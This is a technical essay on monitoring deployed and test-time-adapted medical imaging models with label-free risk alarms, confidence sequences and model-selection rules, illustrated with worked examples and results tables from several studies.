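Suppose a hospital tests each week's scans for a rise in errors and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the error rate never rises and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the hospital instead tests all the scans collected so far, successive tests share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out that correcting for this with a stricter limit for every test ignores the overlap and makes the alarm too insensitive.

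They use a confidence sequence instead. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the hospital can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

A confidence sequence, which stays valid however often it is checked, needs a wider margin than an ordinary bound. For a quantity between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts an ordinary one-sided bound √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) away from the average of n cases, where α is the accepted chance of error. A crude confidence sequence allows an error chance of only α/(n(n+1)) at the look after n cases, so that the chances add up to α over all possible looks. With α = 0.05, this widens the margin after 1,000 cases from 3.9 to 9.2 percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter sequences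 that also allow the true error rate to drift.

Their alarm goes off when the lower bound on the error rate at the new site exceeds an upper bound on the error rate at the source by more than a tolerance. Harmless shifts therefore don't set it off, but they can set off an alarm on the inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an input alarm on a model at Clalit Health Services that predicted hospitalization from 48 patient features. In mid-2023 the alarm detected a shift in one blood test result, lactate dehydrogenase. The shift could have affected the predictions if the model had relied more on that result. For an imaging model, a new scanner could set off an input alarm whether or not the diagnoses got worse.

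Podkopaev and Ramdas's method requires true labels from the new site, though these may arrive late. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the scarcity of such labels among the main obstacles to monitoring clinical AI.

### Replacing the labels with uncertainty

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this alarm to models that keep adapting and to streams without labels. They monitor the risk, which is the average loss. If an error counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, the risk is the error rate. The null hypothesis, which the alarm tries to reject, is

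(1/t) · Σ R_k(p_k) ≤ R_0(p_0) + ε for every t

where p_k is the model after adapting to batch k, R_k(p_k) is its risk on cases like those in that batch, and the sum runs over the first t batches. R_0(p_0) is the source model's risk at the source hospital, and ε is the tolerance.

The method needs labelled source images, 1,000 in most of the experiments. An upper bound on R_0(p_0) comes from the source model's errors on them. For each new batch, the method then works as follows:

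1. Adapt the model as usual.
2. Run the adapted model on the labelled source images and record which predictions are wrong and how uncertain each one is. Uncertainty is 1 minus the highest class probability.
3. Choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong predictions from correct ones on those images.
4. Flag every image in the new batch whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold.
5. Compute a lower bound on the average error rate so far from the share of images flagged.
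6. Raise the alarm if this bound exceeds the upper bound on the source risk plus ε.

The third step maximizes the F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FN + FP), where TP counts the errors flagged, FN the errors missed and FP the correct predictions flagged. Schirmer and colleagues refit the threshold for every adapted model because adaptation changes the scale of the uncertainties. Tent lowers them, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer images even if the error rate stayed the same. The uncertainties must tend to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but they needn't be calibrated.

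The lower bound starts from an identity:

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share unflagged but wrong

Without labels, a hospital can observe only the share flagged. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the average share flagged but correct at the new site is no larger than the same share for the source model at the source hospital, plus the average share unflagged but wrong at the new site. It follows that

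average error rate ≥ average share flagged − share flagged but correct at the source

Their Proposition 1 also covers graded losses, such as 1 − Dice. It multiplies the right-hand side by a loss threshold τ, because every case with a loss above τ adds at least τ to the total. If τ is 0.3 and the difference between the two shares is 0.35, the average loss is at least 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. The bound is therefore looser for graded losses. Schirmer and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the bound's usefulness for segmentation is unknown.

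### The bound in numbers

The table gives an invented example. The source model is wrong on 10% of scans at its own hospital. At the new hospital, the adapted model fails in one of two ways, making most of its errors either with low confidence or with high confidence.

| Share of scans | Source hospital | New hospital, uncertain errors | New hospital, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 7% | 26% | 7% |
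| Flagged but correct | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Unflagged but wrong | 3% | 6% | 33% |
| All flagged | 12% | 35% | 12% |
| True error rate | 10% | 32% | 40% |
| Lower bound before sampling margins | – | 30% | 7% |

With 1,000 labelled source scans, the sampling margin is about 4 points for the source error rate and another 4 for the share flagged but correct. Suppose the margin for the share flagged at the new hospital has also shrunk to 4 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm level is 10 + 4 + 5 = 19%. For the uncertain errors, the lower bound is 30 − 4 − 4 = 22%, so the alarm goes off. For the confident errors, the lower bound is below zero, so the alarm does not go off even though the error rate has quadrupled.

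The assumption holds in both cases, and confident errors make it easier to satisfy because they increase the side of the inequality that must be larger. The assumption protects the hospital from false alarms but not from silent degradation.

The alarm may also never detect smaller failures, because adding patients shrinks only the margin for the share flagged. The two source margins stay at 4 points each. If the bound remains 2 points below the true error rate, as it does for the uncertain errors, the error rate must exceed 25% before the alarm can be expected to go off. A model that settled at 20%, twice the source rate and above the tolerated 15%, would probably never trigger it.

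### Which failures the alarm caught

Schirmer and colleagues tested Tent, SAR, CoTTA and SHOT on four streams of non-medical images. SHOT trains partly on the model's own predicted labels. Two of the streams were Yearbook, which contains American school portraits, with training images up to 1969 and test images from 1970 onwards, and FMoW-Time, which contains satellite images of land use, with test images from 2015 to 2017. The tolerance was 5 percentage points, and the guarantee allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

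| Stream | Did the error rate exceed the limit? | Label-free alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unchanged | No | Silent |
| ImageNet-C, strongest noise | Yes, immediately | Within 25 batches |
| Yearbook | Yes | Similar to ImageNet-C |
| FMoW-Time | No, though it rose steadily | Silent |

The results were the same for all four adaptation methods. Twenty-five ImageNet batches contain 800 images, so a hospital that scans 50 patients a day could need up to 16 days to detect an equally severe failure.

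When the noise increased gradually, the monitor with labels detected the rise in error first, and the label-free monitor detected it soon after. Schirmer and colleagues consider the extra delay fairly small, but they warn that it could be too long where late detection has serious consequences. A simpler alarm that uses uncertainty in place of the true loss did much worse. It missed the rise in three of four cases and every failure on Yearbook, and it gave a false alarm for CoTTA on unchanged ImageNet images.

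Schirmer and colleagues used the true labels to check the key assumption and found that it held at most time steps. It failed slightly near the start of some streams, such as FMoW-Time, but the sampling margins at that stage are still wide enough to offset small violations. It failed persistently only for the unadapted source model under the strongest noise. A hospital would need labels from its own stream to run the same check, and the researchers leave a label-free version for future work.

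The alarm also detected a model that collapsed when Tent, run with a very large step size, soon made it assign every image to the same class. Confidence does not indicate accuracy after such a collapse, but the alarm probably still worked because its threshold is refitted on labelled source images. A model that always predicts one class is wrong on nearly all of them, so the refitted threshold flags almost everything, including the new images. The source images would not help detect a model that still worked on them and failed only on images from the new scanner.

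The uncertainty-based alarm did not work for every adaptation method. It failed under severe shifts with T3A and STAD, which change only the final classification layer. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class prototype, a typical internal representation of that class, gave a tighter bound. A hospital could easily choose an unsuitable measure and never find out, because the alarm would not go off.

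The experiments did not include plain recalibration. It could make the threshold unreliable, because the labelled source scans don't match the model's new statistics. The hospital would also need the source scans. In the experiments, reducing their number from 1,000 to 100 delayed the alarm little or not at all, but Hoeffding's margin for the source error rate widens from 4 to 14 percentage points, so small rises in error should become harder to detect.

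### Failures that start late

The alarm tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, including errors made by earlier versions of the model. A long good record can therefore hide a recent failure. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100 batches and then jumps to 40%. Ignoring sampling margins, the average passes 15% after 20 more batches. If the jump comes after 1,000 good batches, the average takes 200 more batches to pass 15%.

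As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any of them rejects. The recent tests then contain no old successes. But if new tests keep starting, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the hospital can control only the average time between false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee of this kind for settings where speed matters more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a related method whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error, so slight degradation would still take longest to detect.

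### Fixed models and hospital data

Schirmer and colleagues build on an alarm for models that do not adapt, which Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. The alarm uses a second model to predict the first one's errors and tracks how often the predicted error is high. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues assume that the share of false flags never rises above its source level. This is stricter than Schirmer and colleagues' assumption because unflagged errors can't make up for extra false flags. When Schirmer and colleagues applied the earlier bound to adapting models, the stricter assumption failed in nearly every setting.

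Amoukou and colleagues tested their method on American census data, using models trained in one state and tested in others. It detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. They counted any rise in error as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small. On artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm on a fixed network while gradually adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The error rate passed the limit at step 600, but the alarm never went off. A monitor with one labelled image per step raised an alarm at about step 800, and their own method, which adds 15 unlabelled images per step, did so at about step 760. The missed failure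 doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the network did not adapt and its threshold therefore never changed.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of alarm, D3M, which gives a network a final layer that can produce many slightly different sets of predictions. D3M finds the set that disagrees most with the network's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually high compared with disagreement on source data. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the Camelyon17 tissue slides and on hospital records used to predict death within 14 days, among other data. They report few false alarms when a shift did no harm, and detection rates competitive with other methods when it did.

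D3M tests one batch at a time, so using it weekly would bring back the problem of repeated looks. Its reference values are also for a fixed model. Adaptation could change how much the sets of predictions disagree without changing accuracy, and the hospital would then need new reference values. None of these studies monitored an adapting model on medical images.

### A silent alarm does not show that adaptation helped

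Even a perfect alarm with every label would show only whether the error rate had passed a threshold, while the hospital wants to know whether recalibration helped. Suppose again that the source model errs on 10% of scans at its own hospital and the tolerance is 5 points, so the alarm goes off when the error rate exceeds 15%.

| Source model's error, new site | Adapted model's error, new site | Alarm on the adapted model | Better model |
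|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 14% | Silent | Source |
| 30% | 14% | Silent | Adapted |
| 20% | 35% | Goes off | Source |
| 40% | 25% | Goes off | Adapted |

Either model could be better whether or not the alarm goes off, because the alarm tests whether the adapted model is good enough without comparing it with the source model. Podkopaev and Ramdas make this explicit with an optional fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy. In the last case, a hospital that restored the source model after every alarm would raise its error rate from 25% to 40%. AETTA's reset rule doesn't compare the two models either.

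The missing comparison matters in practice. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting models that adapt using outcomes revealed later, with alarms based on the same prediction scores. The adapted version did worse than the unadapted one in 29 of 30 evaluations. The alarms were also unreliable, because their guarantee requires exchangeable scores, whose order carries no information, and the forecasts overlapped in time. Alarms went off even for models that did not adapt, though much less often when the forecasts started from separate points. Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee similarly assumes independent cases, which a hospital would violate by counting several slices or repeat scans of one patient as separate cases.

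### Monitoring both models

A hospital could keep the source model running in the background and monitor both it and the adapted model. The alarm would give a lower bound on each model's error rate, but two lower bounds can't show which model makes fewer errors. If the bounds are 25% for the source model and 12% for the adapted one, the adapted model's true error rate could still be 40%.

An alarm for the source model and none for the adapted one would most strongly suggest that adaptation helped. If the assumption holds, the source model's alarm is good evidence that the model has become worse than the limit. The lack of an alarm for the adapted model could mean that adaptation worked or that the adapted model makes confident errors. The source model's alarm is also less dependable than the adapted model's, because its threshold stays fixed, its assumption failed under the strongest noise,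 and the alarm on a fixed network never went off in Zhang, Cai and colleagues' test.

To prove that the adapted model is better, the hospital would need an upper bound on that model's error rate that lies below the lower bound for the source model. *StreamLTT* (2026) can certify that risk is within a limit by rejecting the null hypothesis that it is too high, and it allows for dependence between cases. But it needs measured losses, and for a diagnosis those require labels.

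The identity behind Schirmer and colleagues' bound could also give a label-free upper bound, under the opposite assumption. The share of unflagged errors at the new site would have to be no larger than the source share of unflagged errors plus the new site's share of cases flagged but correct. The new site's error rate could then be at most its flagged share plus the source share of unflagged errors. For the uncertain errors in the invented example, this gives 35 + 3 = 38%, above the true 32%. For the confident errors, it gives 12 + 3 = 15%, which is too low, since the true rate is 40%.

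## How often do label-free checks keep the worse model, and how do a few labels compare?

A monitoring alarm does not compare two models, so a hospital still needs a rule for choosing between them. Researchers can test such a rule by letting it choose without labels and then scoring its choice with labels they held back. Gu and colleagues did this for segmentation, and Xiong and colleagues for diagnosis. In both studies, most of the label-free rules frequently chose a model worse than the source model. Expert labels for a couple of dozen scans can give much stronger evidence if the hospital labels the right scans.

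### Four rules for choosing without labels

On each of their ten segmentation transfers, Gu and colleagues gave several rules the same five models: the source model and versions of it adapted with recalibration, Tent, SAR and EATA. Of the 40 adapted models, 26 scored lower than their source model, 10 scored higher and 4 scored the same. The rules were:

- The entropy rule took the model with the lowest average prediction entropy.
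- The mask score combined entropy with the size of the marked area and the number of separate pieces.
- A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, compared the source and adapted models' outlines on up to six images and chose the better ones. This was GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.
- The combined rule used both the mask score and the vision-language model's preference, and rejected implausible masks.

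| Rule | Models replaced, of 10 | Harmful replacements | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the source model | 0 | 0 | 0.483 |
| Lowest entropy | 9 | 5 | 0.460 |
| Mask score | 8 | 4 | 0.460 |
| Vision-language model | 3 | 1 | 0.496 |
| Combined rule | 2 | 0 | 0.502 |
| Oracle | 4 | 0 | 0.558 |

The oracle's row follows from the Dice scores that Gu and colleagues list for each model. Five of the entropy rule's nine replacements (56%) were harmful, only slightly below the 65% expected from picking adapted models at random. Half of the mask score's replacements were harmful. Using either rule would have left a hospital with a lower mean Dice than never adapting its models.

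### The combined rule's formula

The mask score q depends on the average entropy H, the share r of the image that the model marks, the number n of separate pieces, and the share r₀ that the structure should normally fill.

q = 0.50 · max(0, 1 − H) + 0.35 · [1 − min(1, |r − r₀| / (4 · max(r₀, 0.05)))] + 0.15 / (1 + max(0, n − 2))

Certainty therefore contributes up to half of the score, a normal size up to 35%, and having no more than two pieces the remaining 15%. The combined rule compares the adapted model with the source model:

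z = Δq + 0.20 · (p − 0.5) − 0.02 · min(2, |log(r/r_s)|) − 0.01 · min(2, |log(n/n_s)|)

Δq is the adapted model's q minus the source model's, and r_s and n_s are the source model's values of r and n. p is the share of comparisons in which the vision-language model chooses the adapted outlines. The last two terms penalize large changes in area or in the number of pieces. If the system cannot draw overlays for the vision-language model, it subtracts 0.05 instead of using p.

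An adapted model is eligible if it meets all of these conditions:

- Δq is at least 0 and z is at least 0.03.
- The marked area is between 0.2 and 4 times the expected area.
- The masks are neither empty nor severely fragmented.
- If the system has identified a semantic shift, one that changes more than the images' appearance, p is at least 0.67.

If several models are eligible, the one with the highest z goes forward.

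The outright rejections are needed because an empty mask can score higher on q than a mask with the right area. If a structure normally fills 10% of the image, a model that marks nothing and is completely certain gets 0.50 + 0.26 + 0.15 = 0.91. A model that marks a single region of exactly the right area, with an average entropy of 0.2, gets 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.90. Some candidates did fail this severely, with SAR and EATA both scoring a Dice of zero on three transfers where the source model had scored between 0.38 and 0.74.

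Gu and colleagues describe the combined rule as requiring agreement among the signals, but the formula is a weighted sum, so one signal can outweigh another. If the vision-language model picks the source outlines in every comparison, this lowers z by only 0.10. If the area and number of pieces stay the same, a fall of 0.26 in average entropy is enough to offset that and reach the threshold. A fall of 0.06 is enough if the vision-language model favors neither set of outlines. The rule could therefore still accept a model that Tent has made confidently wrong, unless the vision-language model strongly favors the source outlines or the system has identified a semantic shift.

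### What two good replacements prove

The combined rule accepted two changes, Tent for one model that segments retinal photographs and recalibration for another. It missed a large improvement for the liver model and a smaller one for the whole-heart model. Overall, it raised mean Dice by 0.019, about a quarter of the oracle's gain of 0.075.

Two replacements are too few to show that the rule is safe. If a share h of its replacements were harmful in the long run, the chance of seeing no harm in two would be (1 − h)². That chance is 5% when h is 0.78, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 78%. Lowering the bound to 10% would take 29 harmless replacements in a row.

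There is some evidence that the rule did better than chance, because picking two of the ten transfers at random, and then a random adapted model for each, would improve both only about 5% of the time. But Gu and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by hand, and they say that using them to limit the risk of harm would require independent calibration. They also used the reference masks to ensure that all 20 images in each adaptation pool contained the structure. A hospital without labels would have to find such images another way, or allow for images where an empty mask is correct.

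The system's label-free rule for classifiers did worse. A classifier has no outline to inspect, so the rule relies mainly on confidence. It rejects models that put nearly every image in one class and requires a confidence-based score to rise by at least 0.03. The rule harmed 4 of 13 transfers, by up to 0.082 AUROC, and the mean AUROC was 0.809, compared with 0.810 for the source models.

Combining signals helps most when they fail on different models. Suppose 60 of every 100 recalibrations are harmful, and a check passes 30% of the harmful ones and 80% of the helpful ones. Then 18 harmful and 32 helpful models pass, so 36% of the passing models are harmful. If the hospital also requires a pass from an equally good check with independent errors, about 5 harmful and 26 helpful models remain, so 17% are harmful. The second check changes nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Entropy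 makes up half of the mask score, so entropy and the mask score overlap heavily. The vision-language model also takes the scan as input, so its mistakes are more likely to be different.

### Thirteen rules and over a thousand candidates

Xiong and colleagues tested label-free selection on a much larger set of models. They used ten adaptation algorithms that train a network on labelled source images and unlabelled new ones together, a heavier intervention than recalibration. The networks detected Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, or glaucoma on two types of retinal image. For each algorithm, they tried three adaptation strengths and saved 50 versions of the network per training run. Each scenario included eight or nine algorithms, so each selection rule had 1,200 or 1,350 adapted models to choose from.

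The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients with the disease and the accuracy on patients without it. A model that classifies every patient as healthy scores 50%. The oracle's choices averaged 84.5% across the eleven scenarios.

The table shows how far each rule fell short of the oracle on average, calculated from the results for each scenario. The last column counts the scenarios in which the rule's choice was worse than an ordinary source model, meaning the version of the unadapted network with the lowest error on held-out source images. This source model, which a developer could choose without labels from the new hospital, averaged 73.8%.

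| Rule | Needs labelled source images | Average shortfall, points | Choice worse than source model, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEV-N | Yes | 10.4 | 5 |
| Source-Risk | Yes | 11.3 | 6 |
| DEV | Yes | 11.3 | 5 |
| ClassAMI | No | 11.3 | 6 |
| MCC | No | 12.8 | 9 |
| Corr-C | No | 13.0 | 7 |
| InfoMax | No | 13.1 | 6 |
| TransScore | No | 14.1 | 8 |
| SND | No | 14.6 | 9 |
| IWCV | Yes | 15.1 | 7 |
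| BNM | No | 17.1 | 6 |
| MixVal | No | 22.2 | 10 |
| Entropy | No | 30.4 | 10 |

The chosen model was worse than the source model in 94 of the 143 combinations of rule and scenario, or 66%. DEV-N was the only rule whose choices had a higher average than the source model, and its average of 74.2% was only slightly higher. DEV-N measures errors on labelled source images and gives more weight to images that resemble the new ones.

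Choosing by entropy was the worst rule by a wide margin. In seven of the eleven scenarios it picked a model with 50% to 53% accuracy, about what a network would score by giving almost every patient the same diagnosis. InfoMax rewards both confident predictions and a varied mix of predicted classes. Its average shortfall was less than half that of entropy.

The best rule differed between scenarios, so a hospital could not fix this by picking a better one in advance. Even the best rule for each scenario, which can be identified only with labels, fell an average of 6.4 points short of the oracle. Rules that ranked one algorithm's models well could rank another's backwards. On one retinal scenario, the BNM rule's rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.88 for one algorithm and −0.42 for another.

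Comparing models from different algorithms was even harder. On one pair of brain MRI datasets, Source-Risk had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy among one algorithm's models, but −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten highest-scoring models from each algorithm. A good overall ranking also doesn't guarantee a good choice, since only the top-ranked model is used. On the same datasets, ClassAMI ranked the pooled models better than InfoMax did, but its top choice was less accurate (81.0% against 83.2%).

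Like the choice among Tent's settings, a pool this large probably overstates the risk for a hospital choosing between one recalibrated model and its source model. The pool also contained only adapted models, so no rule could have selected the source model.

Combining the rules' choices worked better than relying on any one rule. Xiong and colleagues averaged the predictions of all the models that the 13 rules picked, one per rule from each algorithm. This ensemble scored 78.0% without labels from the new site and beat the ordinary source model in ten of the eleven scenarios. In the other, a pair of chest X-ray collections, it scored 55.1% against the source model's 68.6%. Part of the gain may come from averaging many networks, which could also be done with a group of source models. The ensemble requires training with every algorithm, so a hospital that receives only one finished model could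 not build it.

### Learning from earlier deployments

A selector can also learn from past deployments where labels later showed which choice was best. Jhawar and Wang compared several such selectors on everyday images and measured regret, the accuracy lost relative to the oracle's choice. On CIFAR-100-C, they tested each selector on a type of image damage absent from its training data.

| Basis for the choice | Regret on CIFAR-100-C, points | Regret on DomainNet-126, points |
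|---|---|---|
| Always keep the source model | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Entropy | 4.14 | 4.89 |
| Changes in the source model's outputs over time | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A selector based on how the network's internal representation groups images by class had a regret of 1.17 points on CIFAR-100-C. Selectors can therefore do much better than keeping the source model, at least on deployments like those they learned from. On DomainNet, the entropy selector did worse than keeping the source model, even though it had learned from labelled outcomes. Jhawar and Wang did not test medical images. To train such a selector, a hospital group would need labelled results from many earlier transfers.

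### One, five and twenty labels for segmentation

Gu and colleagues also gave their system a few labelled images from the new site. The table compares the system with always fine-tuning, which here means training the last part of the network on those images.

| Labelled images | System, mean Dice | Harmful replacements | Always fine-tune, mean Dice | Harmful replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.502 | 0 | – | – |
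| 1 | 0.516 | 1 | 0.457 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.694 | 0 | 0.737 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.774 | 0 | 0.697 | 1 |

Most of the improvement at five and twenty labels comes from supervised training, which the system is allowed to do with five or more labels. One label, used only for selection, raised the mean Dice from 0.502 to 0.516. When Gu and colleagues turned supervised training off, twenty labels raised it to only 0.527.

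With one label, the system made different choices than under the label-free rule. For the retinal model trained on cropped images, it now picked Tent, which scored 0.707, over recalibration, which scored 0.520. But it no longer accepted the improvement to the other retinal model. Its one harmful replacement lowered Dice on the prostate from 0.792 to 0.791, a negligible loss. With five labels, the system accepted the recalibrated liver model, which it had rejected with zero labels and with one.

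Five labels were not always enough to find the best model. In a separate run on the same liver shift, the system used five labels to choose a fine-tuned model, which scored 0.256 on the remaining images. In another experiment, it used five labels to choose recalibration, which scored 0.391. The experiments used different test images, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large.

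The number of labels a hospital needs depends on how much recalibration changes Dice. Suppose the change varies across scans with a standard deviation of 0.10. The hospital would need about seven labelled scans to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.13 at the 5% significance level, and about 200 to detect an average change of 0.02. Dice changed by more than 0.13 in most of the ten transfers, so a few labels could often have been enough to tell whether recalibration helped.

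### Twelve labels for classification

For classifiers, Gu and colleagues tested whether requiring an improvement over the source model prevents harm. They labelled 12 images from each new site, or 18 in one nine-class task. They did this with four random sets of images for each of 13 transfers, giving 52 decisions. One rule took the model with the highest AUROC on the labelled images. The system's own rule used the same models and labels, but replaced the source model only if the evidence favoured the change.

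For each labelled image, the system compares the probabilities that the adapted and source models give to the correct class. It then draws 2,000 samples from these differences, with replacement, and averages each one. It accepts the adapted model if the average is positive in at least 90% of the samples, or 75% in a less cautious setting. Usually, the average gain on the labelled images must also be at least 0.005. If there are too few images for this comparison, the score must improve by at least 0.05.

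| Rule | Harmful choices, of 52 | Mean AUROC | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest AUROC on the labelled images | 13 | 0.827 | 0.343 |
| Improvement over the source model required | 9 | 0.839 | 0.184 |

Requiring an improvement cut the share of harmful choices from 25% to 17%. That is a difference of four of the 52 choices, which could easily be due to chance. Even if the requirement had prevented four harmful choices and caused none, an ordinary two-sided test would give p = 0.125. The choices also come from only 13 transfers, so they are not independent.

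A small set of labelled images can lead to the choice of a much worse model. When the system moved a chest X-ray classifier to another hospital's images, one set of 12 labelled images led it to choose an adapted model with a test AUROC of 0.617 over the source model, which had 0.788. In 12 of the 13 transfers, the system's choice depended on which images Gu and colleagues had labelled.

The rule also measures something different from AUROC. Suppose a source model gives two sick patients a disease probability of 0.50 and a healthy patient 0.40. Its average probability for the correct class is 0.53, and its AUROC is 1 because both sick patients rank above the healthy one. An adapted model gives the sick patients 0.99 and 0.35 and still gives the healthy patient 0.40. The average probability for the correct class rises to 0.65, but the AUROC falls to 0.5.

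A few labels help less when there are many models to choose from. In Xiong and colleagues' five brain MRI scenarios, choosing whichever of the 1,350 candidates was most accurate on five labelled scans gave an average accuracy of 79.0%, below the ordinary source model's 82.4%. The average rose to 82.7% with 15 labelled scans and 84.6% with 25, while the oracle reached 92.5%. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five scans right, so about 42 of 1,350 such models would have a perfect score. With 100 labelled photographs, Cygert and colleagues usually came within one percentage point of the oracle, but they chose among far fewer models.

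### Labelling only the disagreements

A hospital comparing two classifiers can make much better use of its labeling effort by labeling only the scans on which the models disagree, which were 24 of 200 in the earlier example.

Suppose the adapted model is right on 18 of the 24 and the source model on 6. On these 200 scans, the adapted model's accuracy is higher by (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points. A sign test shows whether this could be luck. If the models were equally good, each would win a disagreement with probability 1/2, as in a coin toss. The chance that one particular model wins at least 18 of 24 is

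(C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)) / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 = 0.011

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 24 scans. Either model could have come out ahead, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, about 0.02. With 17 wins it would be 0.06, so 18 is the smallest number that meets the usual 5% standard.

Labelling 24 scans at random would be far less informative. The two models would disagree on only about three of them, and even if the adapted model did better on all three, the p-value would be 0.25. A sign test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, and with exactly six, the same model must do better on all of them.

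The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the adapted model's share of wins runs from about 53% to 90%. If the models disagree on 12% of all patients, the gain is between 0.8 and 9.6 percentage points. The test can also miss a real benefit. If the adapted model truly wins three-quarters of disagreements, it has only a 61% chance of winning at least 18 of 24, the number needed for significance at the 5% level. With 30 disagreements, from about 250 scans, the chance of a significant result rises to 80%.

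A sign test counts every error equally, which may not suit a hospital. The adapted model's 18 wins could all be false alarms it avoided, and its 6 losses could all be cancers it missed. The hospital can use the expert's labels to count disagreements on scans with cancer separately from those on scans without. The expert should not know which model gave which diagnosis, and each patient should count only once. Because the other 176 scans remain unlabelled, the test doesn't establish whether either model is good enough to use.

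In segmentation, the two models' masks almost always differ somewhere, so there are few scans on which the hospital can ignore the choice. It could instead label the scans with the largest possible loss according to Verma's envelope. Suppose it labels 20 of 100 scans and finds that the adapted model improves Dice by an average of 0.08 on them. If the envelopes of the other 80 scans average 0.01, the adapted model's mean Dice over all 100 must be higher by at least

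(20 × 0.08 − 80 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.008

This works only if the original and recalibrated models produce nearly identical masks on the unlabelled scans. Recalibration often changes the masks much more than that. When it does, the hospital would do better to label a random sample of scans and compare the two models' Dice scores on each one.
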